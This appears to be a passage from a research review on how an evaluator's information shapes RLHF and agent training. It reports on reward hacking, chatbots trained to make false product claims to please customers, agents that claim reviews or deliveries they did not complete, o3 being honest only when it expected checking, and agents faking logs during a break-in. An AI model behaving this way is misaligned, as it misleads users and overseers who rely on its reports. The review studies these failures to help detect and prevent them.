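None of the three runs measured misleading behaviour itself. The critics reply that hacking the reward model seems to be a precondition for hacking people. They cite the argument in the original paper, by Wen and colleagues, that reward models inherit the weaknesses of human raters, so a policy that exploits one may also exploit the other. But a policy can become more accurate and more misleading at the same time.

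Suppose a policy gets 50 of 100 questions wrong and people accept 41% of the wrong answers, or about 20 errors. Training then cuts the wrong answers to 28, as in run C, but makes them convincing enough that people accept 65% of them, or about 18 errors. Accuracy has improved and people accept slightly fewer errors in total, but a person who sees a wrong answer is much more likely to believe it. The 41% and 65% rates come from the original human study with the task-specific reward model. The corresponding rates for run C are unknown, but they would be worth measuring because its prompt told the policy to be assertive and to focus on persuasiveness.

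### Did checked quotations reach the reward model?

The new prompts may have brought information about the story back into run D. The policy's prompt stated that an external fact checker would compare each quotation with the story and mark it as verified or unverified, and that the policy would lose points for unverified quotations. The reward model's prompt explained the marks and instructed it not to trust anything unverified.

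If a program really did this in run D, the reward model was partly informed. It could not read the story, but a mark on each quotation showed whether the words appeared in it. Invented quotations, one of the original policy's main ways of winning approval, would then have counted against the policy. The disappearance of reward hacking in run D would therefore be evidence for the critics' broader view that what the evaluator knows matters, but not evidence about access to the full text.

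If no program checked the quotations, the prompts could still have discouraged made-up evidence. The policy was warned against inventing evidence, and the reward model was told to distrust unmarked quotations, which might simply have made it stricter.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll don't list a quotation checker among their changes or say whether one was active in run C or D. Inspecting the code that builds the reward model's input should settle this with very little effort, and anyone who wants to interpret run D should do so before training anything.

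### The runs that are missing

| Open question | Run or measurement that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the new model or the new prompts remove the pattern in run D? | Llama 3.1 with the original prompts and no full story |
| Did checked quotations matter? | Run D with the checker on, and again with it off |
| Whose access to the story raised accuracy? | The full story for the policy only, and for the reward model only |
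| Does the story remove reward hacking where it actually occurs? | The original policy and prompts, with the full story for the reward model |
| Did wrong answers become more convincing? | People or a fixed judge grading wrong answers from before and after each run |

The fourth row matters most for the dispute, because run D did not produce the falling accuracy that the critics set out to explain.

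Llama 2's limited context makes this run difficult but possible. Only the reward model needs the whole text, so the policy's input can stay the same. A reward model with a longer context could score both arms, with the story included in its input for only one of them. The experiment could also use only QuALITY's shorter texts. Some have about 1,500 words, or roughly 2,000 tokens, and would fit within Llama 2's limit along with the question and the argument.

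The first row offers another starting point. If Llama 3.1 shows the pattern with the original prompts, the experimenter can restore the story in that long-context setup. At the critics' three days per run, five seeds for each of the two arms would take about a month on one machine like theirs.

Wen and colleagues' run with an answer key is similar to the missing run. It did not use a new model, so it is better evidence than run C that the evaluator mattered in the original setup. However, using the answer key also removed the reward for the argument.

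The same run is also relevant to a second comment from the forum. The reader who asked about the numbering had also asked Fable 5, an AI model, to search the original code for bugs. Fable 5 found the shortened inputs and a few possible errors in the PPO implementation, which the reader had not checked. Wen and colleagues had taken the rise in correctness under the answer key as a sign that their implementation was right. The rise makes a serious training error less likely, but it would not reveal a small one.

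### The reply from the original team

The forum version of the critique ends with a reply from the original team, which the later conference version leaves out. The reply has two parts, one about intention and one about realism.

The researchers say they were studying whether training on flawed supervision leads a model to deceive human evaluators, so they used flawed rewards deliberately to imitate such supervision. One reward, the two-test rule for programs, had a built-in flaw, and the others were learned from people's imperfect preferences. The researchers call the work a model organism, a term borrowed from biology for a system built to study a problem under controlled conditions.

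The researchers say they did not intend the policy to deceive people. They had not prompted it to deceive, fine-tuned it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They object to calling misbehaviour intentional whenever a reward can be hacked, because the label would then cover misbehaviour learned from ordinary preference models and from automatic metrics such as ROUGE, which scores a summary by its overlap with a reference text.

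They also argue that the effect on people was unintended, because the policy's behaviour towards people differed so much from the flaw in the reward. In the question task, the reward model had limited information, and the policy learned to persuade human readers with selected evidence and strong arguments. In the programming task, the reward used only a small number of tests, and the policy learned to write obscure programs that passed the tests people wrote.

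They make two points about realism. First, shortening inputs is common in popular reinforcement-learning software, including trlx, the library they used. They concede that leading laboratories may be able to afford training on long texts, but many other companies may not. Second, they say they left the story out of the task-specific reward model's input to simulate evaluators who have too little time to check a long article for every answer, not to put the evaluator at an unfair disadvantage. They cite two debate experiments in which the judge also lacked the text: the one by Khan and colleagues, and *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) by Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, which had also supplied example answers for fine-tuning their policy.

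They end by calling intentionality a spectrum. They still claim that their model organism shows unintended deception, but accept that others may draw the line elsewhere. They also think it is worth studying how details such as shortened inputs affect the deception of people.

### Is a reward model without the story realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll answer that developers would treat both gaps as serious bugs, since anyone preparing training data would want the policy and the reward model to have enough information for the task. They object that the judges in the debate experiments lacked the story but had other help.

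| Evaluator | Could read the story | Other help |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges in a debate (Khan and colleagues) | No | An opposing argument and checked quotations |
| Human judges of a single consultant (Khan and colleagues) | No | Questions to the consultant and checked quotations |
| Reward models in the original QuALITY training | No | None |
| Human evaluators at the end of the original study | Yes, for three minutes | They could look up a quotation |

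The help made the human judges in the debate far more accurate. The reward models had no such help, and they also faced arguments from a policy that was being trained to get high scores from them. The debate studies justify withholding the text to test whether some aid can make up for it, but not withholding both the text and the aid and then calling the result ordinary supervision.

The argument about time also has a problem. Wen and colleagues trained the task-specific reward model on verdicts from the debate experiment, whose judges they describe as having no time limit. The reward model was therefore trained to imitate people who could take as long as they wanted but could not read the story. Only the final evaluation used people who could read the story but had limited time. The argument also doesn't apply to the general reward model, which is the one the critics retrained, because Chatbot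 Arena's users wrote their own prompts and were not skimming long articles to check an answer.

But the original team's case for the time limit is stronger than the critics allow. In the final evaluation, people had the story but only three minutes, and even before PPO their verdicts were right only 57% to 59% of the time. That is no better than the 60% that Khan and colleagues found for judges without the story. The comparison is rough because the people, questions and scoring differed. Still, a text seems to help evaluators very little if they don't have time to read it, and rating work under time pressure is common enough.

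An evaluator who has the story can look up a suspicious quotation even when short of time. A policy that invents evidence will therefore sometimes be caught, so training will discourage this behavior somewhat. The original reward models could never catch invented evidence because they didn't have the story.

The case against shortening the inputs is also mixed. The critics note that Llama 3.1, which has a much longer context, came out a couple of months before the original paper and would have been relatively easy to use. But they could barely fit full stories on eight expensive processors themselves, which suggests it would not have been so easy. A small company might well shorten its inputs, but it is less likely to train on the resulting questions if it knew that nearly nine in ten had become unanswerable.

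The disagreement over intention is partly about words. The original team can reasonably call the result unintended, since nobody told the policy to deceive. But a deliberately flawed model organism provides a different kind of evidence from the standard pipeline that the paper describes. The forum reader had taken the study as an example of naturally arising misalignment, and found that later papers had cited it that way. This reader accepted that the study shows that badly built RLHF can produce a misleading model, which is a much weaker claim than saying RLHF does so by default.

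### When real evaluators lack the information too

The reply raises a difficulty for using any informed run as the baseline. If the people who rate a model's answers cannot check them, the uninformed run is the realistic one, and no developer can provide the conditions of the informed run. Misleading behaviour that disappears with an informed evaluator would still occur in practice.

The informed run is still a useful test of cause, and it also shows how much a developert might gain by supplying the missing information. But an experimenter has to look at how rating is done to find out whether real evaluators lack that information. The critics accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in production systems trained on user feedback, and they doubt only how far it happens when developers train on ratings from hired annotators.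 A developer can give an annotator the source text, but a user who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject often has nothing to check the answer against.

Many evaluators fall between the two extremes, and neither extreme predicts well what they will reward. Take an evaluator who checks a share v of answers against the story and judges the rest by the argument, with the same acceptance rates as the informed and uninformed evaluators in the earlier story example. If a is again the share of answers with a persuasive argument and c the share that are right, the average reward is

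(1 − v)(0.50 + 0.30a) + v(0.10 + 0.80c).

Learning to persuade every time adds 0.30(1 − v). Going from 50% to 90% correct adds 0.32v.

| Share of answers checked | Gain from persuading | Gain from being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 48% | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 80% | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.32 |

An evaluator at any level between zero and 100% rewards both persuasion and correctness, so a policy trained by it may well improve at both. Researchers would miss this if they looked only for rising reward with falling accuracy.

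Wen and colleagues list the lack of evaluators with different abilities as a limitation of their study, and suggest testing how the conclusions change with such evaluators. An experimenter could also vary how much of the story the evaluator sees. In addition to reward models with no story and with the full text, one could see only checked quotations. Another could see about 750 words, as many as a person can read in three minutes, chosen by searching the story for terms in the policy's argument. This last model would come closest to the hurried evaluator that Wen and colleagues say they wanted to simulate.

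## Showing the evaluator later outcomes, tool outputs or the whole dialogue

An experimenter can give an evaluator missing information before training begins. When a chatbot gives advice, that information may be the outcome, which does not exist yet. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated the outcome and trained shopping chatbots on the preferences of evaluators who knew none, part or all of it.

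### The shopping task

Each conversation is about one type of product, such as televisions, with three items on sale. Each item has a price and a description that lists each of eight features as present, absent or unspecified. The chatbot can read the full table of prices and features. The customer needs one particular feature, such as 8K resolution, but cannot see the features and has to ask about them. At the end, the customer buys one item or none.

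The true reward in this experiment is the customer's utility:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing;
- −1 if the item lacks the required feature;
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price the customer paid.

A customer who pays $1,500 for a suitable television when another suitable one costs $1,000 gets a utility of 0.67.

Llama-3.1-70B played both the customer and the evaluator, which picked the better conversation from each pair. Liang and colleagues used 10,000 of these choices per task to train smaller Llama models with PPO or DPO. With immediate feedback, the evaluator chose after the customer's decision but before seeing its result. With partial hindsight, it also received limited information about the result, such as whether the item met the requirement. With oracle hindsight, it received all the outcome information.

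The policy could read the table in every condition, so it always had the information it needed to answer truthfully. This makes the comparison cleaner than the repeated story experiment, which restored the text to both the policy and the reward model.

### Satisfied customers with the wrong television

The results for Llama-2-7B show how far satisfaction and utility can separate. Satisfaction runs from −1 to 1 here.

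| Training method | Evaluator's information | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Only an unsuitable purchase has a negative value, −1, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed. Their ratings were still close to the maximum. In one example, no television on sale had 8K resolution. The policy trained on immediate feedback told the customer that two did, while the policy trained with partial hindsight said that none did.

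Immediate feedback did more harm with PPO than with DPO. This is probably because a PPO policy keeps producing new replies for the reward model to score, so it can find flattering claims that are rare in DPO's fixed set of comparisons.

Partial hindsight left a lot of room for improvement. If the three kinds of feature description are equally common and an unspecified feature counts as missing, at least one of the three items is suitable about 70% of the time, so perfect advice would average 0.70. A customer who learns only that the television has 8K resolution doesn't find out that a cheaper one had it too, so the evaluator has little reason to prefer the chatbot that mentioned the cheaper one. Liang and colleagues describe satisfaction and utility as aligned under oracle hindsight and show this in graphs of the training runs. Their tables comparing the training methods omit oracle hindsight,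 so it is hard to say how much the extra information added.

The fall in satisfaction from 0.97 to 0.41 is also hard to interpret because the table doesn't specify whether customers of the hindsight-trained policy gave their ratings before or after learning the outcome. If they rated afterwards, satisfaction may have fallen because they were better informed, not because the conversations were less pleasing.

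### The same ratings from people, with different outcomes

A 200-person study by Liang and colleagues avoids this problem because everyone rated the chatbot twice. The study used two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO, one on immediate feedback and the other on partial hindsight. Participants asked about features and prices, read pre-generated replies, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the item.

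| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first rating serves as a common uninformed evaluation of the two policies. It hardly differs between them, even though one policy's advice left people much worse off. The first rating had no significant correlation with utility for the policy trained on immediate feedback, but it did for the other policy. A researcher who had collected only the first ratings would have concluded that hindsight made no difference.

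The p-values, some as low as 4 × 10⁻⁸, make the evidence look stronger than it is. The study used only ten shopping scenarios, and people who shared a scenario and a policy reacted to the same pre-generated material, so their responses are not fully independent. But the hindsight-trained policy did consistently better across the scenarios, which means one or two unusual scenarios probably do not explain the result.

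Liang and colleagues trained the policies only on shopping conversations, but the effects extended to other tasks. On a two-option version of TruthfulQA, the policy trained with hindsight was more accurate than the one trained on immediate feedback. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise made-up information in a response, Llama-3-8B scored 0.57 before this training, 0.50 after training on immediate feedback and 0.58 after training with partial hindsight. Most of the gap between the two trained policies therefore came from immediate feedback lowering the score. On the hallucination tasks of the TrustLLM benchmark, hindsight raised the score from 0.44 to 0.50, while the policy trained on immediate feedback scored 0.43.

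### Why the chatbot must not influence the simulated outcome

The outcomes came from a world model, a language model prompted to predict what would happen after the customer's decision. Liang and colleagues argue that its predictions must not depend on what the chatbot said. Let z be the customer's state of mind after the conversation, and let EU(s, z) be the utility to expect if the world is in state s and the customer acts on z. The value of the conversation before and after the outcome is then

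V_before = the average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from what the customer believes given z

V_after = the average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from the world model

The chatbot affects z in both cases. Before the outcome, it can raise the value by changing the customer's beliefs, for example by claiming that a television has 8K resolution. Afterwards, the claim can still change which television the customer buys, but not that television's actual features.

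This works only if the world model doesn't read the conversation. Otherwise the simulated television might display 8K because the chatbot said it would, and the simulation would confirm the false claim. Liang and colleagues therefore leave the conversation out of the world model's prompt.

Suppose the world model gets 20% of outcomes wrong at random. It labels a suitable television as suitable 80% of the time and an unsuitable one as suitable 20% of the time. Leading a customer to a suitable television still has a 60-percentage-point advantage, and no sales talk can reduce it. Now suppose the world model takes the conversation as input and, after a confident claim, labels an unsuitable television as suitable 70% of the time. The advantage drops to 10 percentage points, and a more convincing claim would reduce it further.

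Liang and colleagues tested a weak world model by simulating outcomes with the chatbot's own 7B model instead of the 70B one. After PPO, utility was 0.12 instead of 0.18, still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback.

Even with an independent world model, a policy can earn higher ratings without producing better outcomes. If the world model regularly overrates expensive televisions, a policy can gain by recommending them, without having to influence the simulation. The evaluator also still reads the conversation along with the outcome, so a charming chatbot may get a better rating for the same result.

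### What several levels of information add

A comparison of two runs can show that information matters, but an experimenter needs three or more levels of information to see when adding more stops helping much. If partial hindsight were nearly as good as oracle hindsight, a developer could collect only one easily obtained fact per purchase. Intermediate levels also help to rule out an effect of the longer prompt, since partial and oracle hindsight both add text about the outcome.

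The levels can also differ in how long the evaluator waits. Liang and colleagues prove a bound for an evaluator who sees the first N steps after the conversation. If each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, the estimated difference in utility between two policies is off by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 9 for N = 0, about 3.1 for N = 10 and 0.05 for N = 50. The bound always shrinks with more hindsight, but the actual error may stay the same or grow. For example, a laptop that works for a month and then fails looks better after a week than it did in the shop. An experimenter who tries only one short delay could therefore find that hindsight doesn't help, or even hurts, when a longer delay would have helped.

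### When an agent reports on its own work

When an agent edits files or runs commands, the log of its actions usually already contains the missing information, but the grader may not see the log.

The table shows the average reward for an agent that completes 60% of its tasks, both when it admits its failures and when it always claims success. Each success earns 1 and each admitted failure earns 0.

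| What the grader sees | Admits failures | Always claims success |
|---|---|---|
| The final report only | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| The final state only | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| The report and the log, with 0.5 deducted for a false claim | 0.60 | 0.40 |

An agent can gain reward by making false claims when the grader relies on its report. A grader that checks only the final state gives the agent no incentive to lie or to tell the truth.

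*EnvOpt* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies AI systems that build training tasks for other models. One such system produced a task about delivering audio clips. In two attempts at it, the agent tried to send the clips to a download tray without permission, and the tool rejected the delivery. The agent apologised for the error in one attempt, but in the other it wrote that it had "prepared and delivered the bundle". In both attempts it later got permission, delivered the clips to the approved shelf and received full reward. The program that graded the attempts checked the choice of clips, the delivery receipt and the final state, but not the log.

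GRPO can reinforce a false claim even when true and false reports earn the same reward. Suppose six of eight attempts earn 1 and two earn 0. The average is 0.75, so each of the six is 0.25 above it, and training makes all six more likely whether or not their reports were true. But in the recorded attempts at the audio task, every attempt got full reward, which leaves GRPO nothing to reinforce. The case therefore shows that the reward did not depend on honesty, but not that the policy learned to lie from it.

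Huang and colleagues' own method produced a checker for a different task, archiving files before deleting them, that reads the action history as well as the final state. This checker rejected a solution that the earlier version could accept, even though the solution included an extra, forbidden archive. The method also raised benchmark scores, but it changed the tasks, the checkers and the choice of what to train on, so those gains cannot be credited to reading the action history.

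### How often agents claim work they did not do

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured false completion claims in finished models. They asked twelve models to review collections of 100 to 519 files, such as a payment system's code or a set of mathematical proofs. Every collection fitted in every proprietary model's context window. A program read each run's log and counted a file as touched if a tool's output included at least one line unique to that file. The researchers had also planted defects in the files.

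An LLM judge then compared the agent's report with the list of files it had and had not touched.

| What the agent did | Share of 1,140 runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files out and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files out without mentioning it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files out and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

The agents left out files in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of the reports from those runs were misleading, either by making a false claim or by not mentioning the omission. Agents that admitted leaving files out missed the most defects, but their readers at least knew that the review was incomplete.

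In a separate experiment, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents, extra copies of the model that take over part of the work. With subagents, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the misleading share of those reviews rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. As a share of all 600 runs, misleading reviews fell from about 46% to 31%. A reader who receives a random review is therefore less likely to be misled when subagents are used, though an incomplete review is even less likely to come with a warning.

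### Where the false claims come from

Smyth and colleagues did no training and write that testing whether training pressure causes overclaiming is beyond the scope of their work, but they offer two possible explanations for overclaiming. Graders may have been unable to tell finished work from work that merely sounded finished, so models learned to sound finished. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did what they reported. A model could then learn either to finish the work or to report it finished, and the difference would appear only on harder tasks. An informed grader would help in the first case but not in the second, because there were no false claims in training for it to catch.

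OpenAI writes in *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) that reasoning models may learn to lie about completing a task to get a high reward during training. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts, o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. In real ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI found deception in 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's reasoning responses. In a separate post, OpenAI lists pretending to have completed a task among the most common failures of its deployed models.

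The launch post attributes the problem to the pursuit of reward but does not mention graders. Smyth and colleagues' summary of the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's technical safety report, is more specific. It says OpenAI attributes o3's false claims about its actions to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts, and reports reducing the problem by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. This diagnosis is valuable because it comes from the model's developer. But GPT-5 differs from o3 in many ways besides this training, so comparing them is no substitute for comparing two training runs that differ only in what the grader can see. The problem also persisted in the later GPT-5.6 models, which gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews.

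Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found more direct evidence that training made o3's behaviour depend on its beliefs about the grader. They took checkpoints from an o3 training run without safety training and fine-tuned two copies of each on different sets of invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewards completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other reversed the roles. In tests of honesty, the two copies of an early checkpoint behaved much alike, while those of a late checkpoint differed widely according to what they had learned about the grader. This means that a policy may report honestly only while it expects someone to check. The result doesn't show that missing logs taught o3 to make false claims, because the experiment changed the policy's beliefs about the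 grader and not the grader's information.

### Training with graders that read the record

Some developers already train agents with graders that can read tool outputs. The judge in *ParaAgent* (2026) receives the user's task, the tool results and the final answer. An answer that passes all three checks gets a reward of 1.5. If the tool results do not support the answer's claims, the reward cannot exceed 0, and an answer to an information-seeking task with no tool evidence gets −0.5. Under these rules, an agent that invents a result cannot get a higher reward than one that honestly reports failing to find one.

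Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, trained a search agent with a reward model that reads the retrieved documents. They had examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant that had all passed a final-answer check. In 33.2% of these answers, the cited pages did not provide independent support because several drew on the same original source. A grader that only compares the answer with a reference cannot detect this.

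Their reward model labels each answer from 1 to 7. An answer gets 1 if a citation is missing, 2 or 3 if it depends on a single source, 4 if it overlooks a conflict between sources, and 7 if it passes every check. The researchers kept the questions and retrieved documents fixed and trained Qwen3-8B to write the answers, with (label − 1)/6 as the only reward. After 200 steps, a separate judge's average label on 512 questions had risen from 2.83 to 4.19, and the share of answers labeled 5 or higher from 19.1% to 40.2%.

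This shows that a policy can learn from a grader that reads the evidence. But Zhao and colleagues did not train another policy with the documents hidden from the same grader, so we don't know how much of the gain depended on them. Their second run used a less accurate reward model, and the share of answers labelled 5 or more was about ten percentage points lower. Both reward models could read the documents, so that comparison only tests the effect of the grader's accuracy. The labels also measure use of evidence rather than correctness, and an answer can cite two independent sources that are both wrong.

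One of their checks would be useful in any informed run. If all the support in the retrieved documents goes back to one source, no truthful answer can earn a label above 3. A higher label on such a question means the judge made a mistake or the policy has learned to pass off copies as independent confirmation.

### When the record is too long or distracting

A complete log can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, and a judge that receives it may not use it well. The benchmark paper *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) found that LLM judges get worse as logs get longer, especially when comparing two logs. When a task needed no tools, judges often preferred agents that used them anyway over agents that answered directly. A policy trained on such a judge's preferences could raise its reward by padding its log with needless tool calls.

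Showing the evaluator only part of the log is also risky. In *OSReward* (2026), judges decided from the last five screenshots whether an agent had completed a task on a computer. On tasks of more than 16 steps, their false-positive rate rose from 0.20 to 0.37, because they could not confirm the earlier steps from the final screens.

Asking the evaluator a narrower question may work better than giving it a longer prompt. *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers* (2025) tested a Qwen judge on 925 attempts that people had marked as correct or incorrect. The judge agreed with people 65.3% of the time when it assessed the final answer, and 74.6% of the time when it assessed whether the agent had made all the necessary tool calls. Both the criterion and the evidence changed, so the gain can't be attributed to the information alone.

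Smyth and colleagues gave their judge only the agent's report and a list of touched and untouched files, instead of long logs. This works for claims that a program can check, such as which files an agent opened or which tests passed, but it misses anything the experimenter did not think to count.

### A training comparison for agents' reports

To test whether graders that can't see logs cause overclaiming, an experimenter could train an agent on file reviews with four versions of the same grader. File reviews suit this test because the agent already has its tool outputs in its context, so the experimenter only has to change what the grader sees.

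| Run | What the judge sees besides the report |
|---|---|
| Report only | Nothing |
| Neutral list | The names of all the files, without marking which ones the agent read |
| Computed record | How much of each file the agent read |
| Full log | Every command and its output |

All four judges would get the same instruction to mark down claims that the evidence contradicts, and everything else would stay fixed, as in any informed run. The difference in results between the computed record and the neutral list measures the effect of the information, since both give the judge a list of files to read. If the full log works less well than the computed record, the judge is probably overlooking evidence in the longer text.

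The training tasks must include reviews that the starting policy often leaves unfinished. Otherwise nearly every claim of completion is true, and the log can reveal few false ones. Two more training runs on short reviews, one with the report-only judge and one with the computed record, would test the second explanation. If both resulting policies overclaim on long reviews, missing logs are not the cause.

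A model trained successfully with the informed evaluator might read every file, leaving few incomplete reviews to examine. For the final test, the experimenter can therefore limit tool calls so that no model can finish. An honest report must then always admit that the review is incomplete, and the share of misleading reports can be compared across training runs.

The computed record should count the lines read, including those read by subagents. If one line were enough for a file to count as read, the policy could learn to open each file and read only the top. In Smyth and colleagues' study, 17.8% of the runs that touched every file had read less than half of the text.

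The judge needs extracts from the log to assess claims that a program cannot check. Searching the log for terms from the agent's report will find evidence about what the agent mentioned, but not about failures it left out, so the extracts should also include every error message and a random sample of other steps. Before training, the experimenter can insert false claims into reports whose full logs fit in the judge's prompt, and compare how many the judge catches with the extracts and with the full log.

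Agents sometimes try to fake their logs. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The agents expected a grader to inspect their logs, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

A policy's honesty may depend on what it believes about its grader, so the final test should use two prompts, one saying that the log will be checked and one saying that the reader will see only the report. If the policy trained with an evaluator that saw the log is honest only under the first prompt, it has learned when false claims are likely to be caught.

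A similar comparison would work for earlier dialogue. Suppose a user mentions a nut allergy at the start of a conversation and asks for a recipe ten messages later. A judge given only the last message may approve a recipe with almonds. A judge given the whole dialogue would have the allergy information, but the rest of the conversation might bias its verdict. A third judge could be given the last exchange and a plain list of the user's requirements, so that it has the facts without the persuasion. In some test conversations, the user should change the request halfway through. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, weak judges often gave credit for completing the original plan in such cases, even though the record they were given included the change.

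## Separating what an evaluator knows from how strictly it judges

Giving an evaluator the missing context may also change how many answers it accepts. If the informed evaluator is stricter, either the added context or the added strictness could explain a difference between the runs. Yue and Vance varied information and strictness separately in 814 runs that trained models to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know".

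### A reward for answering or abstaining

The policies were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each run trained a policy with GRPO on 750 questions from one dataset and tested it on about 750 others. An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. If the evaluator makes no mistakes, the policy should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

A lenient evaluator weakens the incentive to abstain. At its default setting, a Qwen3.5-9B judge accepted 87% of Llama's right answers and 49% of its wrong ones on PopQA, a set of short factual questions. An answer with a 30% chance of being right therefore earned 0.3 × 0.87 + 0.7 × 0.49 = 0.60 on average, more than the 0.5 for abstaining. After training with this judge, Llama abstained on 1% of new questions, compared with 10% after training with the answer key.

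| Evaluator | How it grades an answer |
|---|---|
| Answer key | A program compares the answer with the accepted answers |
| Reference-free judges | Five models with 8 to 13 billion parameters see only the question and the answer |
| Stronger judge | Claude Sonnet 5.5 also grades without a reference |
| Informed judge | The Qwen judge gets the same prompt plus a line with the correct answer |
| Majority vote | The answer must match the one that at least 20 of the untrained policy's 32 samples agree on |

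The majority vote uses no labels and no judge. If fewer than 20 samples agree on a training question, only "I don't know" earns a reward.

### Setting how much a judge accepts

Each reference-free judge returns a probability that the answer is correct, so the experimenter can make it stricter by raising the threshold for acceptance. Yue and Vance set thresholds at which a judge accepted 50% or 35% of the untrained policy's answers, and another at which it accepted as many as the answer key. These are the figures for the Qwen judge and Llama's answers on PopQA:

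| Setting | Threshold | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Fewest right answers it could reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 | 80% | 49% | 13% | 3% |
| Matched to the answer key | 0.80 | 64% | 18% | 26% | 23% |
| 50% cut | 0.94 | 49% | 6% | 42% | 41% |
| 35% cut | 0.98 | 37% | 2% | 56% | 56% |

The last column follows from arithmetic. If a share ρ of the answers is right and an evaluator accepts a share A of all answers, it must reject at least 1 − A/ρ of the right ones, whatever it knows. Here 83% of the answers were right, so an evaluator that accepts 64% of all answers must reject at least 1 − 0.64/0.83, or 23%, of the right ones. At the 35% cut, the Qwen judge rejected no more right answers than it had to. Knowing the correct answers could have changed which ones it rejected but could hardly have changed the number.

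Prompt wording is a less predictable way to control strictness. When Yue and Vance told the Qwen judge to accept only answers it was certain about, the share of correct answers it rejected rose only from 11.2% to 12.6%. But Zhou found that, on the same 1,920 programs, switching from a strict to a lenient instruction took Llama and Mistral judges from accepting too few to accepting far too many.

To measure the effect of strictness alone, Yue and Vance also trained policies with an evaluator that used an answer key but rejected some right answers at random, at rates from 20% to 70%. Random rejections make the evaluator stricter on all kinds of questions equally. They compared each judge-trained policy with the three random-rejection policies that abstained about as often as it did.

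### What knowing the answers adds

An evaluator with the correct answers might teach a policy which of its own answers to trust. To test this, Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with a rule applied to the untrained policy. The rule samples 32 answers to every question and abstains on the questions where the samples agree least, matching the trained policy's abstention rate. On a scale from 0 to 100, policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points lower than this rule. Policies trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points higher and those trained with the informed judge scored 1.0 higher, but the intervals for both of these differences included zero.

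Out of every hundred new questions, training with these three evaluators changed 1.5 to 2.0 wrong answers into right ones and 1.1 to 1.5 right answers into wrong ones. Training on the majority vote, which contains no outside knowledge, also changed answers in both directions. Compared with that run, knowing the answers added a net 1.2 correct answers per hundred questions with the informed judge, 0.8 with Sonnet and 0.4 with the answer key. Sonnet also helped decide which answers counted as right, but the gain remained when Yue and Vance used only the answer key to grade them.

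The gain is small because the evaluator can only choose among answers the policy already gives and isn't available for new questions. Training mostly taught the policy to use its own uncertainty without sampling 32 answers.

The majority vote did nearly as well as the answer key, scoring 0.2 points lower on average over the six combinations of policy and dataset (interval −1.1 to 0.7). It did clearly worse in one of them, Qwen on TriviaQA, where the untrained policy often repeated the same wrong answer. So a policy's doing better with an answer key than with a judge doesn't by itself prove that it needed an evaluator who knew the answers, since one without the judge's particular errors may be enough.

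### How twelve verdicts removed a category

Seventeen of the PopQA training questions were about the capital of a former state, such as Yugoslavia. Llama answered 12 of them correctly before training. At the 35% cut, the Qwen judge rejected 11 of those 12. It gave "Rome" a 96% probability of being the correct capital of the Roman Republic, but the threshold was 98%.

Yue and Vance then tested the trained policies on the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones that were not in the training questions. Before training, Llama could name 187 of the former-state capitals and all 65 present-day ones. After training with the strict Qwen judge, it answered "I don't know" for 98% of the former-state capitals it could name before and 1% of the present-day ones. After training with the answer key, Sonnet or the informed judge, it gave that answer for at most 2% of the former-state capitals.

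After training, Llama could still name most of the capitals it had refused to give. When Yue and Vance prevented the trained policy from outputting "I don't know", it gave the right answer for 94% of them.

To find the cause, they replaced the judge with a fixed list of verdicts, copied from the Qwen judge at the setting that matched the answer key's acceptance rate, and changed only the verdicts on the 12 former-state answers. Llama refused 5% of the unseen former-state capitals it knew when all 12 answers were accepted, and 90% when all 12 were rejected. Each figure is an average of three runs. The highest refusal rate in any run with accepted answers was 13%, and the lowest with rejected answers was 79%.

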